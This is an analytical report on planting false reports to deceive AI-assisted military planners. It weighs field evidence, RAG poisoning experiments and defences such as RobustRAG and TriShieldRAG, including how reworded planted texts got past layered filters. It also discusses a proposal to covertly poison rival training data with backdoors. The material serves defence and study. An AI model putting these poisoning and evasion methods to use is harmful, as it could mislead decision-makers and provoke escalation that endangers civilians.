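Attackers did much worse outdoors. Zhang and colleagues printed coloured patches designed to confuse three object detectors, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. They assumed the attacker had complete knowledge of the detectors, and digital versions of the patches had cut detection to nearly zero. On the real Jeep, the patches stopped working when the drone was above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

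An attacker cannot choose the angle or distance from which a surveillance aircraft films. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field to work at realistic distances, which rules patches out for anything that moves. Even if a patch fooled the detector in 99% of video frames, the detector would identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it.

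In the radar and audio tests, crude methods worked better than clever ones. Placing simulated foot-wide metal reflectors on vehicles cut a radar detector's score from 57% to 32%, but retraining the detector restored it to 56%, and the reflectors' bright spots might attract a closer look. In the audio test, software identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82% of the time. A sophisticated attack that adds imperceptible noise reduced this to 70%, while lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%.

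The study concludes that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic papers imply. These attacks require too much knowledge and are hard to deliver, and ordinary methods are often cheaper and more effective.

### How far this applies to language models

Zhang and colleagues left deception with decoys for future work, so their study does not directly address false reports. The main obstacle in their study was that a patch fails when the camera is too far away to resolve its pattern. That problem largely disappears with text, because the claim that a brigade has moved can survive translation, copying and summary. Such a claim also does not depend on a flaw in any particular model. Attacks mostly succeeded both in Zou and colleagues' retrieval tests, where the attackers could not query the model that answered, and in Gyevnár and colleagues' dataset experiment,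 where the adversary did not know the questions.

Two experiments suggest that an adversary of a language-model planner should care more about its instructions than its weights. In Gyevnár and colleagues' experiment, instructions to audit every dataset kept most of the false findings out of the write-ups. That effect was far larger than the ten-percentage-point difference between an attacker with complete knowledge and one with none in RAND's picture test, though the experiments are too different for a strict comparison.

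An adversary could partly make up for this by rehearsing. Militaries buy language models from the same companies that sell to the public, so the commanders could try a false story on a similar model to see whether it was persuasive. They could not rehearse the rest of the process, including which items the search software ranks highest and what the classified sources report that day. The commanders have no control over this other evidence, just as RAND's attackers had no control over the camera.

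The finding about crude methods probably carries over best. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) makes a similar point about AI security in general, that mathematical attacks from academic papers may fail in real conditions, and that an ordinary cyber attack on the AI part of a system is often more practical if the attacker has access. For input poisoning, the ordinary method might be to put a false date on a genuine photograph.

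Zhang and colleagues also expected a mix of sensors to defeat most evasion attacks, since a printed patch would not fool radar. But they warned against simple majority voting, because several sensors can fail together. Their example was the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Two of its three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly as she walked her bicycle across the road, and the software discarded its record of her movement whenever it reclassified her. A majority vote would also not help against the 60 real trucks on the border road.

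### Finding out whether it worked

Before the Normandy landings in 1944, Allied codebreakers could read enough German traffic to see that the Germans were accepting a false story about where the invasion would come. Few attackers can see whether their target believes a deception. Without a spy or access to the planner's records, they can only watch what the other side does, and they learn little from that.

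Suppose they plant a report and think there is an even chance that the planner accepted it. If it did, the reserves will move within two days 60% of the time. If it did not, they will move anyway 20% of the time, for some other reason. When the reserves stay put, the chance that the planner accepted the report falls only from 50% to 33%. When they move, it rises to 75%, so one apparent success in four is a coincidence. (These numbers are invented.)

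A planted report can fail to produce a response for many reasons. The collection software may have missed it, the planner may have given it little weight, or the estimate may have risen but stopped just short of the threshold. The commanders would want to plant a second report in some of these cases but not in others, and each additional forgery gives the other side another chance to notice the deception.

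The defender may also fake its response. If its staff discover the forgery, they can leave it in place and move a few visible units so that the attacker's commanders keep trusting a channel that no longer works. According to RAND's study, detection is highly variable and depends on luck and on how often staff make spot checks. Once staff identify an attack on a model, a software fix may take only hours to deploy. An attacker therefore cannot know how long a successful method will keep working, which is a reason to save it for a decision that matters.

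### Affecting one decision and not the next

In the earlier example, the planner moved the reserves when the chance of an attack reached 10% and mobilised at 50%. Suppose the commanders want the first response without the second. Each report they plant has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the planner wrongly counts the reports as independent. The outcome then depends on the planner's starting estimate, which the commanders cannot see:

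| Starting estimate | After one report | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4%, no move | 14%, reserves move | 39%, reserves move |
| 5% | 17%, reserves move | 46%, reserves move | 77%, mobilisation |
| 15% | 41%, reserves move | 74%, mobilisation | 92%, mobilisation |
| 25% | 57%, mobilisation | 84%, mobilisation | 96%, mobilisation |

No number of reports gives the intended result in every row. Two reports work if the planner starts at 1% or 5% but cause mobilisation if it starts at 15%. In the bottom two rows, the reserves would have moved anyway, so the commanders would have done best to plant nothing. The starting estimate might be high because of something the commanders don't know about, such as an intercept from another front.

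An adversary who needs less precision has an easier task. One who would welcome any crisis can keep planting reports, because a stronger reaction than expected would not harm the plan.

### The dispute over feasibility

Writers on military AI disagree about how practical poisoning is, partly because they mean different things by the term. Hershkovitz, in the INSS memorandum, calls poisoning practical and no longer hypothetical. He reasons that an attacker need not breach a classified system, because leaving corrupted material where a future system will collect it may be enough. This takes few resources, while the defender has to devote resources to detection, checking and repair.

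That argument is good evidence that an adversary can get false material into AI systems, but weaker evidence that the adversary can then choose what happens. Hershkovitz's four main cases are the Tay chatbot, the Pravda network, weaknesses in public training datasets, and a research study on models that set doses of a blood-thinning drug. None shows an adversary steering a military decision. In his chapter on military systems, he also writes that patterned camouflage and patches reliably deceive classifiers, which is hard to reconcile with RAND's field test.

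The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study with the NATO Office of the Chief Scientist, argues that military AI creates no vulnerabilities "fundamentally new in kind" compared with existing cyber risks. The consequences differ, however, because once an alliance depends on AI to see and decide, interference with its data can affect its ability to act under pressure. The study still rates people as more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power, because they fall for phishing and lose skills they no longer practise. Its evidence comes from interviews, a workshop and scenarios, not from technical tests.

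This view suits plain deception, which is much older than computers. But the comparison with cyber risks doesn't quite fit, because a forged post or a row of inflatable tanks involves no intrusion for a security team to find. European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* also discusses attack methods that are not unique to AI, but is less reassuring about them. It notes that attacking a system often takes less expertise than building it, and that making AI more resilient often makes it perform worse. In RAND's picture test, for example, scrambling the pixels before the network processed them weakened the attacks but lowered the network's accuracy by 20%.

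In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), an article on the law-of-war site of West Point's Lieber Institute, US Army lawyer Major Aaron Conti proposes that the United States covertly corrupt the training data of rival military AI. The article gives only his own views. He argues that poisoning would be cheap, deniable and expensive to detect, and that it would be useful even if the rival kept using the damaged system, because the rival's officers would trust it less and hesitate.

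Conti means tampering with an AI system's training, so his case does not depend on anyone reading a false report. He also concedes much of the argument against it. He says the most effective method, an engineer inside the rival's programme, is the most difficult and the riskiest. He accepts that rivals are developing countermeasures and could retaliate, and that the United States is especially exposed because it uses so much open-source, commercial and foreign-derived data. He revises the claim that corrupted data would "ensure misidentification", saying instead that it might make errors statistically more likely, which is far short of controlling a decision. Hershkovitz cites Conti's article for several of his own claims about military systems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

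Judging by the military writing that Haver describes, Chinese researchers in this debate mostly worry about receiving polluted data. Conti says that China and Russia are building defences such as dataset validation and anomaly detection, but he names no Chinese document or programme. The evidence shows that Chinese researchers take the problem seriously, but not that an attack on the PLA would work.

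The positions are mostly compatible. Getting false material into a planner's sources looks practical, especially on the open web, but using it to cause a specific decision on a specific day looks much harder. No public case shows that anyone has done this to an AI planner.

### When hesitation turns into a strike

A failed deception can leave the attacker worse off than before. Suppose the commanders flood the planner's sources with contradictory reports, hoping that the other government will wait for better information. Its staff may notice the flood and ask why someone wants them confused this week. The most likely reason is that an attack is coming, so they may decide to strike while they still can. Similarly, if they discover that a picture of full barracks was forged, they have good evidence that the barracks are empty.

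RAND's European branch examined this kind of danger in two studies published in September 2026 for the British Foreign Office. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026) covers command and control (C2), or how headquarters direct their forces. It finds that a state may have an incentive to act first if it doubts that its command system and its ability to retaliate would survive an attack. RAND also warns that states with different styles of command can misread each other. For example, a country where officers review every recommendation might mistake a rival's automated response for a deliberate political decision.

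The other study, RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), uses five scenarios to explore attacks on military AI. It finds that such attacks may favour the side on the offensive, and that ambiguity makes miscalculation more likely. AI systems fail on their own fairly often, so a government that receives a false warning may not be able to tell whether its software malfunctioned or was attacked. If it suspects an attack, it still has to work out who was responsible. A country affected by another's mistake faces the same confusion. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship, Beijing could not easily have told a chatbot's error from a pretext.

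### Nuclear escalation

These mistakes are most dangerous between nuclear powers, even if AI has no role in launching nuclear weapons. Chernavskikh and Palayer examine why in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They distinguish three kinds of escalation: deliberate; inadvertent, in which a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to; and accidental, caused by a mistake or an unauthorised act. A planted signal could contribute to any of the three.

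One reason is that conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with either kind of warhead, and American early-warning satellites watch for both kinds of attack. If the commanders planted a false report that Iskander launchers had left their base, intending only to suggest a conventional build-up, the other side's planner might report preparations for a nuclear strike. An attack on data from such a satellite could look like an attempt to disable a country's nuclear deterrent.

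SIPRI also warns that AI is much worse at predicting human intentions than physical events, such as where a missile will land. Planted signals are often about intentions. The paper cites a 2024 experiment in which language models in fictional crises often chose more escalatory options than human participants. A false warning might therefore reach an AI planner that already tends to escalate, although the models in that experiment are now old.

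The time available to check a warning also matters. Russia and the United States keep some nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes, on warning of an attack. China and India typically store warheads separately from their launchers in peacetime, which leaves longer to discover an error. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov chose not to report what turned out to be a false alarm. SIPRI is concerned that officers may keep their formal role but lose the time and independent information they need to question a warning.

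An Atlantic Council study finds that using AI does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold, which depends on targets, damage and casualties. That may be right about a real attack. But if a report is planted, the damage may exist only in the assessment, and a government could respond before anyone has established that nothing happened.

### Third parties

A third party could exploit this more easily than either rival could. Suppose an armed group wants two hostile neighbours to fight. It posts a forged picture of one army near the border, then a similar picture of the other. Each country's planner recommends a precaution, and each country's satellites then detect the precaution the other has taken. The group can then stop posting forgeries, because the planners now have real evidence of military activity.

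The group does not have to predict either side's threshold precisely, because almost any escalation would suit it. It also risks less from exposure, since each government will probably suspect the other first. RAND expects cheaper and more widely available technology to give non-state actors more scope for such attacks, which it says will make attribution even harder. The unexplained warship tracks near Crimea in 2021 showed that attribution is already difficult, although no public evidence connects them to an attempt to start a conflict.

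The third party might not have a political motive. Whoever moved the front line on the ISW map, for example, may only have wanted to win a bet.

### Allies, civilians and the attacker's own side

An item on the open web reaches everyone who collects from the web. False reports about the brigade could mislead an ally of the commanders into mobilising. They could also lead shipping companies, insurers and airlines to reroute traffic or raise prices. Bresnick and Probasco warn that someone who poisons an opponent's data only to fool a targeting system may also cause economic losses, civilian harm and escalation.

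A message can also reach readers its author did not consider. RAND's *Implications of the future information environment for the UK's nuclear strategy* (2026) calls this "audience cross-pollination" and lists it as a source of misperception. A rumour of mobilisation written for an enemy's planner may alarm the population it describes, who could crowd the roads the army needs.

The attacker's own AI planner may also collect the forgery. The attacker's commanders can prevent this by warning their intelligence staff, but then more people know the secret. If they warn nobody, their planner may report that one of their brigades has moved, or treat the enemy's reaction to the lie as unprovoked. The risk is lower when the false item goes directly into a single controlled database, but that takes an insider or an intrusion.

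Tampering with training data can spread even more widely, because a corrupted public dataset affects every model that learns from it, including civilian ones. Conti suggests limiting the damage with backdoors that activate only in defined military situations. Published experiments on backdoors give little reason to think an attacker could confine the effect that precisely, and the attacker would have no good way to test it inside a rival's system.

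### True warnings dismissed as planted

An adversary may gain more when officials suspect poisoning than when they believe the false data. Hershkovitz argues that suspicion alone leads officials to slow down, overrule their software or abandon it. RAND adds that a military whose AI merely seems vulnerable loses credibility with enemies and allies. An ally that doubts where a warning came from may decline to act on it.

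The three-report example shows how little suspicion this takes. Suppose an attack is coming and three honest sources report it. If the staff see no risk of planting, their estimate rises from 5% to 77% and they mobilise. If they think there is a 2% chance that an adversary would plant all three reports when no attack was coming, their estimate is just under 50% and they do not mobilise. If they put that chance at about 24%, their estimate falls below 10% and even the reserves stay where they are.

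The commanders could create that suspicion with little effort. For a few weeks before the attack, they might circulate forgeries of a build-up, crude enough for fact-checkers to expose quickly. Nobody would need to believe the forgeries, and the commanders would not need to know the planner's instructions or search methods. When genuine pictures of the build-up appeared, the staff would have good reason to doubt them. The forgeries could still backfire by leading the other side to check the border more closely.

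Suspicion also gives officials an excuse to reject evidence they dislike. A government that has staked its reputation on peace with its neighbour can dismiss an unwelcome warning as planted, and its analysts may take days to prove otherwise.

### Ruses, perfidy and protected places

The law of war permits most of the deceptions described so far. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, allows ruses, which are acts that are meant to mislead an enemy or make him act recklessly and that break no other rule. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Inflatable tanks and a false report about a brigade's position clearly qualify, and a misleading manual probably does too.

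Perfidy is different because it abuses the protection that the law gives to certain people and places. It means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects him, or requires him to protect a person or object, while intending to betray that trust. The protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy this way. The standard example is pretending to surrender and then opening fire. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Hague Regulations of 1907 also forbid killing or wounding an enemy treacherously.

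Applied to planted data in an armed conflict, the rules would probably work out like this:

| Planted data | Probable legal position |
|---|---|
| A false report that a brigade has moved | Lawful ruse |
| A troop column labelled as a medical convoy, which uses the label to get close and attack | Perfidy, if it kills, injures or captures anyone |
| A red cross painted on a missile launcher to deceive a satellite | Unlawful misuse of the emblem, even if the launcher never fires |
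| A hospital labelled as a headquarters so that the enemy bombs it | Not perfidy, but probably unlawful under the rules that protect civilians and hospitals |

The ban on perfidy does not cover the false label in the hospital case, because the label removes protection instead of claiming it and so does not invite the enemy to trust in the law. But a ruse is lawful only if it breaks no other rule, and deliberately causing an attack on a hospital would be very hard to reconcile with the ban on attacking one. The side that drops the bomb must also do everything feasible to verify that its target is military, and relying on an unchecked entry in a planner's database might not meet that standard.

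Incorrect data about a protected place can lead to deaths even when no adversary planted it. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) describes an American strike on a school during the Iran war that allegedly relied on out-of-date data. An AI algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people overseeing it missed the error. Nobody has alleged that an adversary planted the data, but reviewers could miss a planted record in the same way.

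Conti applies the principles of distinction, proportionality and necessity to covert poisoning, as good policy in peacetime rather than as binding law, but he does not discuss perfidy. He would like enemy drones to misidentify American vehicles. Making a model mistake a tank for a different tank would look like a ruse, but making it mistake the tank for an ambulance could be perfidy if the crew used the error to attack. That confusion might also endanger real ambulances, because the model could also mistake an ambulance for a tank.

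Lawyers also disagree about whether anyone can betray the trust of a machine. The Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought deceiving a computer system could count as perfidy, while others thought a person had to be deceived. The disagreement has little effect with a decision-support system, because a commander usually reads the false claim. It would matter for a planner with full authority, which could act on a false medical label that no person had seen.

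## Detecting planted evidence and limiting its effect

Only software can catch a false medical label if no person reads it before an AI planner acts on it. Checks can start when a camera or receiver records data and continue through storage, retrieval and assessment. No check catches every kind of planted signal, and the strictest ones also delay genuine warnings.

### Signatures and content credentials

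A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a file since a device or organisation signed it. When a ground station receives a satellite picture, software can compute a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a single pixel. The station signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file still matches the signature. Content credentials, an industry standard for photographs and video, use this method to attach a signed record of which camera or program made a file and how people edited it.

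An intruder who replaced a picture in a supplier's archive could not sign the replacement without the supplier's key. If the signature also covers the date, nobody could pass off a two-year-old picture of the border road as today's. But a camera can only sign the time and place it has recorded, so a phone may sign a false position if someone nearby is spoofing satellite navigation.

A valid signature does not show that the scene was real. A satellite picture of inflatable tanks can be signed like any other. The brigade's commanders could also display a forgery on a screen and photograph it with a camera that issues content credentials, and the new file would have a valid signature. A planner that treated signed files as true would give that file more weight than a resident's genuine but unsigned clip.

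Most material on the web has no signature, and websites often strip credentials from uploaded files, so a missing signature is little evidence that a file is fake. Even official images can lose their signatures, because suppliers crop, correct and compress them. Each step changes the hash, so someone has to sign the new version and link it to the old one. That link is lost if a detector then turns the image into a database entry containing only "40 trucks".

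Hershkovitz writes that signatures give a certainty that statistical filters cannot. He adds that they depend on a trustworthy source, work poorly with large or real-time feeds, and can conflict with privacy rules that require deletion. In 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, with US and foreign partner agencies, issued guidance on AI data security. It covers data used both to train and to operate AI systems and, according to ExecutiveGov, recommends quality controls and provenance checks when data is collected. A military can require these measures in a contract with a satellite company, but it cannot impose them on residents with phones or a neighboring country's army.

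### Source records that travel with each claim

For unsigned material, a planner needs a record of who first observed something, when, and how the report reached the database. If every entry included this record, the planner could group entries by origin and count each group once. The four texts about 40 army lorries would then count only as much as one resident's post.

Software can build many of these groups by following links and credits, matching copies of the same photograph, and looking for shared details such as an unusual number. It must do this before a language model reduces the texts to one-line summaries.

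Classified reports are harder to group by origin because intelligence services hide their sources. Services could give each source a code, so that a reader could see that two reports share a source without learning its identity. But to match reports across two services, both would have to use the same codes. Someone would then have to know the sources of both, which few services would accept easily.

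Counting origins also fails if one adversary controls several of them. The commanders can send trucks down the road, post a video and put radio operators in the convoy. The planner would then count three origins, although the same commanders created all of them. The record therefore needs a second field that lists who could have influenced the source. Anything visible from the border road would be marked as open to influence by the neighbouring army. Before making a major move, a headquarters could then require at least one report that this army could not plausibly have shaped.

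In a commentary for CEPA, a think tank in Washington, Amyn Jan and Mitzi Perdue argue that automated systems must learn not to treat repetition alone as confirmation. They note that people can ask whether sources are independent, but people can check this only if a record of where each item came from survives. Hershkovitz warns that tracking provenance across large, distributed data feeds produces enormous amounts of extra data and needs specialised equipment. The records also help investigators after an attack, deter insiders, and let staff find every summary and briefing that relied on a planted item.

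### Answering from each passage separately

Some false reports will pass these checks and turn up in a search. RobustRAG, a defence from Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, tries to limit how much damage a few of them can do. Ordinary retrieval gives the language model all the passages at once, so one persuasive falsehood can affect how the model reads the rest. RobustRAG keeps them apart:

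1. The search software retrieves ten passages.
2. The model answers the question ten times, reading a single passage each time. If the passage has no relevant information, it answers "I don't know".
3. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within an answer does not raise its count.
4. The software discards keywords with low counts. When all ten passages produced an answer in the short-answer tests, a word had to appear in at least two.
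5. The model answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages.

A simple majority vote shows why this helps. Suppose the question is whether the brigade is in its barracks or at the border, it is really in its barracks, and each passage gets one vote:

| Honest passages that say "barracks" | Honest passages with no answer | Planted passages that say "border" | Winner |
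|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 3 | Barracks |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | Barracks |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | Border |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | Border |

Three planted passages cannot beat seven honest ones that agree, however persuasive they are, but six planted passages beat four honest ones. The third row is the worrying one for a military, because three planted passages are enough when few honest sources address the question, and in the first hours of a crisis there may be no honest report at all.

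Xiang and colleagues mostly tested cases in which one passage in ten was planted. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 37% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and task. With the RobustRAG defence, they succeeded at most 15% of the time. The team could also prove that the answer would stay correct, whatever the planted passage contained, for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions but only 26% to 38% of questions with short written answers. When five of the ten passages were planted, the team could not prove this for any question.

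RobustRAG slightly reduced accuracy on short answers, by 7 percentage points at most. The drop was larger for longer answers. A model's quality score for writing short biographies fell from 78.4 out of 100 to between 63.4 and 71.2, depending on the version of the defence. RobustRAG also took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval. The tests used small or old models, so a current one might lose less accuracy or quality.

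An AI planner might lose more accuracy than these tests suggest, because it has to combine facts. One report may say that a fuel convoy has gone to a village, and another that the brigade's advance party is there. Neither report shows much alone, and a model that reads them separately may answer "I don't know" twice. RobustRAG can put passages in small groups to reduce this problem, but then one planted passage can corrupt a whole group.

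### Successors to RobustRAG and attacks on them

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) is designed to keep more of the original text. It also gets an answer from each document separately, but then uses a second model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It finds the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict each other and gives those documents, in full, to the language model. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one whose documents the search engine ranked higher, on the theory that high positions are harder for an attacker to reach.

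If the contradiction test made no mistakes, this method would remove every planted document as long as fewer than half of the documents were planted. Shen and colleagues' guarantee for an imperfect test covers attacks on up to a fifth of the documents, requires low error rates, and becomes strong only when there are many documents. The contradiction model they chose was right about 91% of the time on ordinary examples and 70% on deliberately difficult ones.

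The guarantee also assumes that a planted document will contradict the honest ones. That assumption holds for an attacker who wants a search engine to recommend a different car. But someone planting a false military report can avoid contradicting the honest ones, for example by acknowledging that ships are loading and adding that the navy does this every spring. Honest military reports also often contradict each other because the situation has changed. A report that a road was empty at dawn and another that it was full at noon may both be accurate.

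*PRA-RAG* (2026) selects the subset of retrieved texts that best resists poisoning. Examining more and larger subsets improves protection but takes more computing and time. Even then, the method works only if the number of planted texts stays below a threshold.

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) reports much weaker results for RobustRAG than its designers did. In the paper's tests, attacks that reworded planted texts to avoid detection succeeded against RobustRAG 73% to 80% of the time. The same kinds of attack succeeded about 12% of the time or less against RAGDefender, the paper's own defence. The researchers had an incentive to choose tests that favoured RAGDefender, and their results do not necessarily contradict RobustRAG's original guarantee, which covers only a limited number of planted passages.

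### Layers that share a weakness

Hershkovitz concludes that no single defence is enough and recommends four layers. Prevention keeps bad data out, resilience limits how much any one item can affect the result, detection looks for bad data that got through, and remediation repairs the damage. He designed them mainly for training data, but they also apply to a planner's inputs, where signatures and source records would be prevention and RobustRAG would be resilience.

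Layered defences help less if the same trick defeats several layers. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a three-layer defence and then attacked it themselves. The first layer screened documents as they entered the store, the second ranked retrieved documents by how trustworthy they seemed, and the third asked three language models from different companies to agree on an answer. The system cut the success rate of Zou and colleagues' attack, in which planted texts open with a copy of the question, from 79% to 1% on one collection of questions.

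Then the team left out the copied question and gave each planted document an ordinary title. All 500 documents passed the first layer. The attack succeeded 62% of the time with the full defence and 56% with no defence. On a second collection, it succeeded 85% of the time with the defence and 86% without it. The first layer had accounted for nearly all of the defence's effect in the original test, and it had relied on one clue that the attacker could remove.

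With that layer out of the way, Mohanty and colleagues varied how many of the five retrieved documents were planted:

| Planted documents out of five | Questions answered with the falsehood | Average agreement among the three models (maximum 1) | Questions on which the system discarded an honest document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11% |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6% |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1% |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0% |
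| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0% |

The three models agreed with each other most in the cases where their answers were almost always wrong. They came from different companies, but they had read the same documents. Without an attack, the models sometimes worded the same answer differently, and the system treated this as disagreement and threw out genuine evidence. The voting layer also needed up to six model calls per question instead of one.

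Tests that measure only how often attacks succeed can miss this second kind of harm. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without poisoning, and with and without a defence. In its tests, existing defences prevented some attacks but also introduced false answers, and the best defence depended on the measure of success. A military choosing between products should therefore ask how each one performs when there is no poisoning.

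### Evidence the adversary did not expect

If most of the available reports could be planted, no way of counting them will settle the question, and the planner needs a new observation. The commanders are best prepared for a photograph of the road on the next scheduled satellite pass. They would find it harder to plan for an unscheduled drone flight, a radar image from another angle, or a check on something they have probably neglected, such as whether the brigade's kitchens are still receiving food.

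Unannounced looks help even if one is unlikely on any given day. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance each day of an unannounced look at the barracks, and that any such look would expose the deception. A deception that has to last a week would have about a 21% chance of surviving (0.8^7). However, each look uses a sensor that staff might need elsewhere, and a drone near a tense border may alarm the other side.

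Krohley argues for more human observation. He accepts that militaries need AI to filter synthetic material, but thinks detection will not be enough. He wants soldiers in the field to work alongside academics and, rather than just collect data points, write assessments in a consistent format that AI platforms can read. He calls human observation "the only reliable way to cut through the noise", but that overstates its reliability, since a patrol can mistake a distant decoy for a tank and an informant can lie. His proposal is most useful for understanding local politics and public mood, which satellites reveal little about, but it requires people on the ground before the crisis begins.

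### Deception as an explicit hypothesis

A planner can choose the right observation more easily after asking what the evidence would look like if someone had planted it. Intelligence analysts have long been taught to list several explanations and look for evidence against each, a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. For the brigade, the list might include a real move to attack, an exercise, an honest mistake, a deception meant to draw the reserves to the border, and activity on the road meant to distract from an attack somewhere else.

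Even a small chance that reports were planted can greatly change how much weight several matching reports deserve, as the earlier probability example showed. Listing deception as a separate explanation also helps staff decide what to check. An attack and a deception might both put trucks on the road, but only the attack would empty the barracks and move large amounts of ammunition.

Gyevnár and colleagues' dataset experiment gives some evidence that this kind of prompting helps AI agents. Agents told to act as sceptical scientists identified deliberate manipulation in 14% of runs, and adding the provenance audit raised this to 59%. The audit's direct question about manipulation was one of five checks, so the increase cannot be attributed to it alone. Gyevnár and colleagues suspect that the question primed the agents to consider malice when another check turned up something odd.

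Staff who suspect deception can also make any evidence fit that suspicion. They may decide that the adversary coordinated the reports if they agree, or wanted to cause confusion if they conflict. To prevent this, staff should write down in advance what would convince them that the reports are genuine. If unscheduled reconnaissance then finds the barracks empty and ammunition moving, they should consider deception less likely, even if the commander preferred that explanation.

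### Comparing planners and testing the inputs

A headquarters could also run two planners and compare their conclusions. Mohanty and colleagues' results suggest that the planners should use different sources as well as different models. For example, one planner could use only the military's own sensors while the other used the web and commercial feeds. If only the second reported a brigade at the border, staff would know to check those feeds and the web for planted material.

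Keeping the planners' sources completely separate is difficult, because the same commercial satellite picture might reach one planner directly and the other through a news report. Each planner would also have less evidence than a single planner using all the sources, and the two would often disagree even when no one had planted evidence. A planner using only sensor data would have little evidence of whether a government was bluffing.

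Comparing agents' findings works better if a single warning raises the alarm than if a majority must agree. In Gyevnár and colleagues' experiment, each of the three agents did its own search and analysis, and different agents caught the poisoning on different topics. When a warning from any one agent was enough, detection rose from 8% to 20% without special instructions, from 31% to 72% with the sceptical persona, and from 77% to 96% with the audit. This approach would also combine the agents' false alarms. The audit produced few on genuine datasets, but reports from a war zone contain many more innocent oddities than a tidy table of statistics.

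Staff cannot know how well these defences work until someone tries to defeat them. In a red-team exercise, a friendly team plays the adversary and plants false items in an isolated copy of the planner's feeds. The organisers record which items the system collected, whether it treated them as true, whether the recommended plan changed and how long staff took to notice. The red team should know how the defences work, since TriShieldRAG looked almost perfect until its designers tested it against an attacker who avoided the main clue it used to detect attacks. The organisers should also include some strange but true reports, so that staff cannot score well by rejecting everything.

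Hershkovitz recommends that such exercises test people too, by giving analysts and decision-makers AI output that is plausible but unreliable. Exercises take experienced staff away from real work, and the organisers have to keep all their fabricated material out of the live database.

### Human review

People can ask questions that nobody built into the software, and officials did stop the boarding of the Chinese ship. But they cannot read everything. Reviewing just 1% of Maven's 6 million pages a day, at two minutes a page, would take 250 people working eight-hour shifts.

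Reviewers therefore need to know which sources affect the recommendation. They can find out by removing each source in turn and rerunning the assessment, which takes 50 extra runs for 50 sources. If leaving out one social media account changes the recommendation from moving the reserves to waiting, a person should check that account first.

The method misses planted items that back each other up. If a false picture and a false clip are each enough to produce a recommendation to move the reserves, removing only one of them leaves the recommendation unchanged. Staff should also remove whole groups of items at once, starting with everything the neighbouring army could have influenced. If the recommendation depends on that group, staff should tell the commander before the plan is approved.

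A reviewer who sees only the planner's summary adds little, because the summary may accurately describe false evidence. To be useful, a reviewer needs access to the original material, enough time to read it and permission to delay the plan.

### How strict checking can backfire

A stricter filter usually catches more planted reports but also rejects more honest ones. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) reports that earlier defences based on majority voting often fail when there are many planted texts, while those that filter aggressively can lose relevant material when there are few.

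*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) gives error rates for several variants of one filter, tested on general-knowledge questions. The last column below shows what would happen to a warning that depends on three honest reports, assuming the filter's mistakes are independent:

| Honest texts rejected | Planted texts missed | Chance that all three honest reports get through |
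|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 10.7% | 88% |
| 14.3% | 5.5% | 63% |
| 40.0% | 7.3% | 22% |

The variant that rejected 40% of honest texts was not the best at catching planted ones, so a high rejection rate does not guarantee safety. The table may also understate the chance of losing a warning. Hershkovitz notes that aggressive filters for training data can remove rare but valid examples, and the first reports of a surprise attack are rare by definition. A majority vote has the same weakness. If nine sources say the border is quiet and a tenth correctly says that tanks are fuelling, the vote discards the warning.

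An adversary can also deliberately overload the people who check evidence. Suppose a team can check 200 suspicious items a day and usually receives 150. If the adversary posts 1,000 forgeries one morning, the queue grows to 1,150 items, and a genuine warning at the back waits nearly six days. If the team checks the most alarming items first, the adversary can make its forgeries alarming. Blocking the websites that carry the forgeries means the team also loses what residents post there.

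Source records can reduce the number of items a person has to check. If 800 of the 1,000 forgeries copy the same three stories, the person needs to check only those three stories and the remaining 200 items. The commanders could respond by making each forgery different, which is easy with modern language models, but they would also need many convincing accounts.

A headquarters can also require more checking for decisions that are harder to reverse. Putting the reserves on shorter notice is easy to reverse, so one plausible report could be enough. Moving them to the border should require a report from a source the adversary could not influence, and mobilisation should require more evidence still. This limits the damage from a planted report while still allowing some response to a true one. But an adversary can still exhaust troops with repeated false alerts, and a three-day check would finish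 too late if a real attack were two days away.

### Whether a more capable planner would do better

A far more capable planner would probably detect more deception. It could examine the shadows in every photograph, trace every claim to its origin and compare each dataset with related ones, which people can do for only a few items a day. It might also be better at predicting how opposing commanders would fake a move and which detail they would probably forget.

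Some of the improvement may not require greater intelligence. A planner that ran a provenance audit without being told to would do better, but its designers would still have to decide how much time it could spend on each item.

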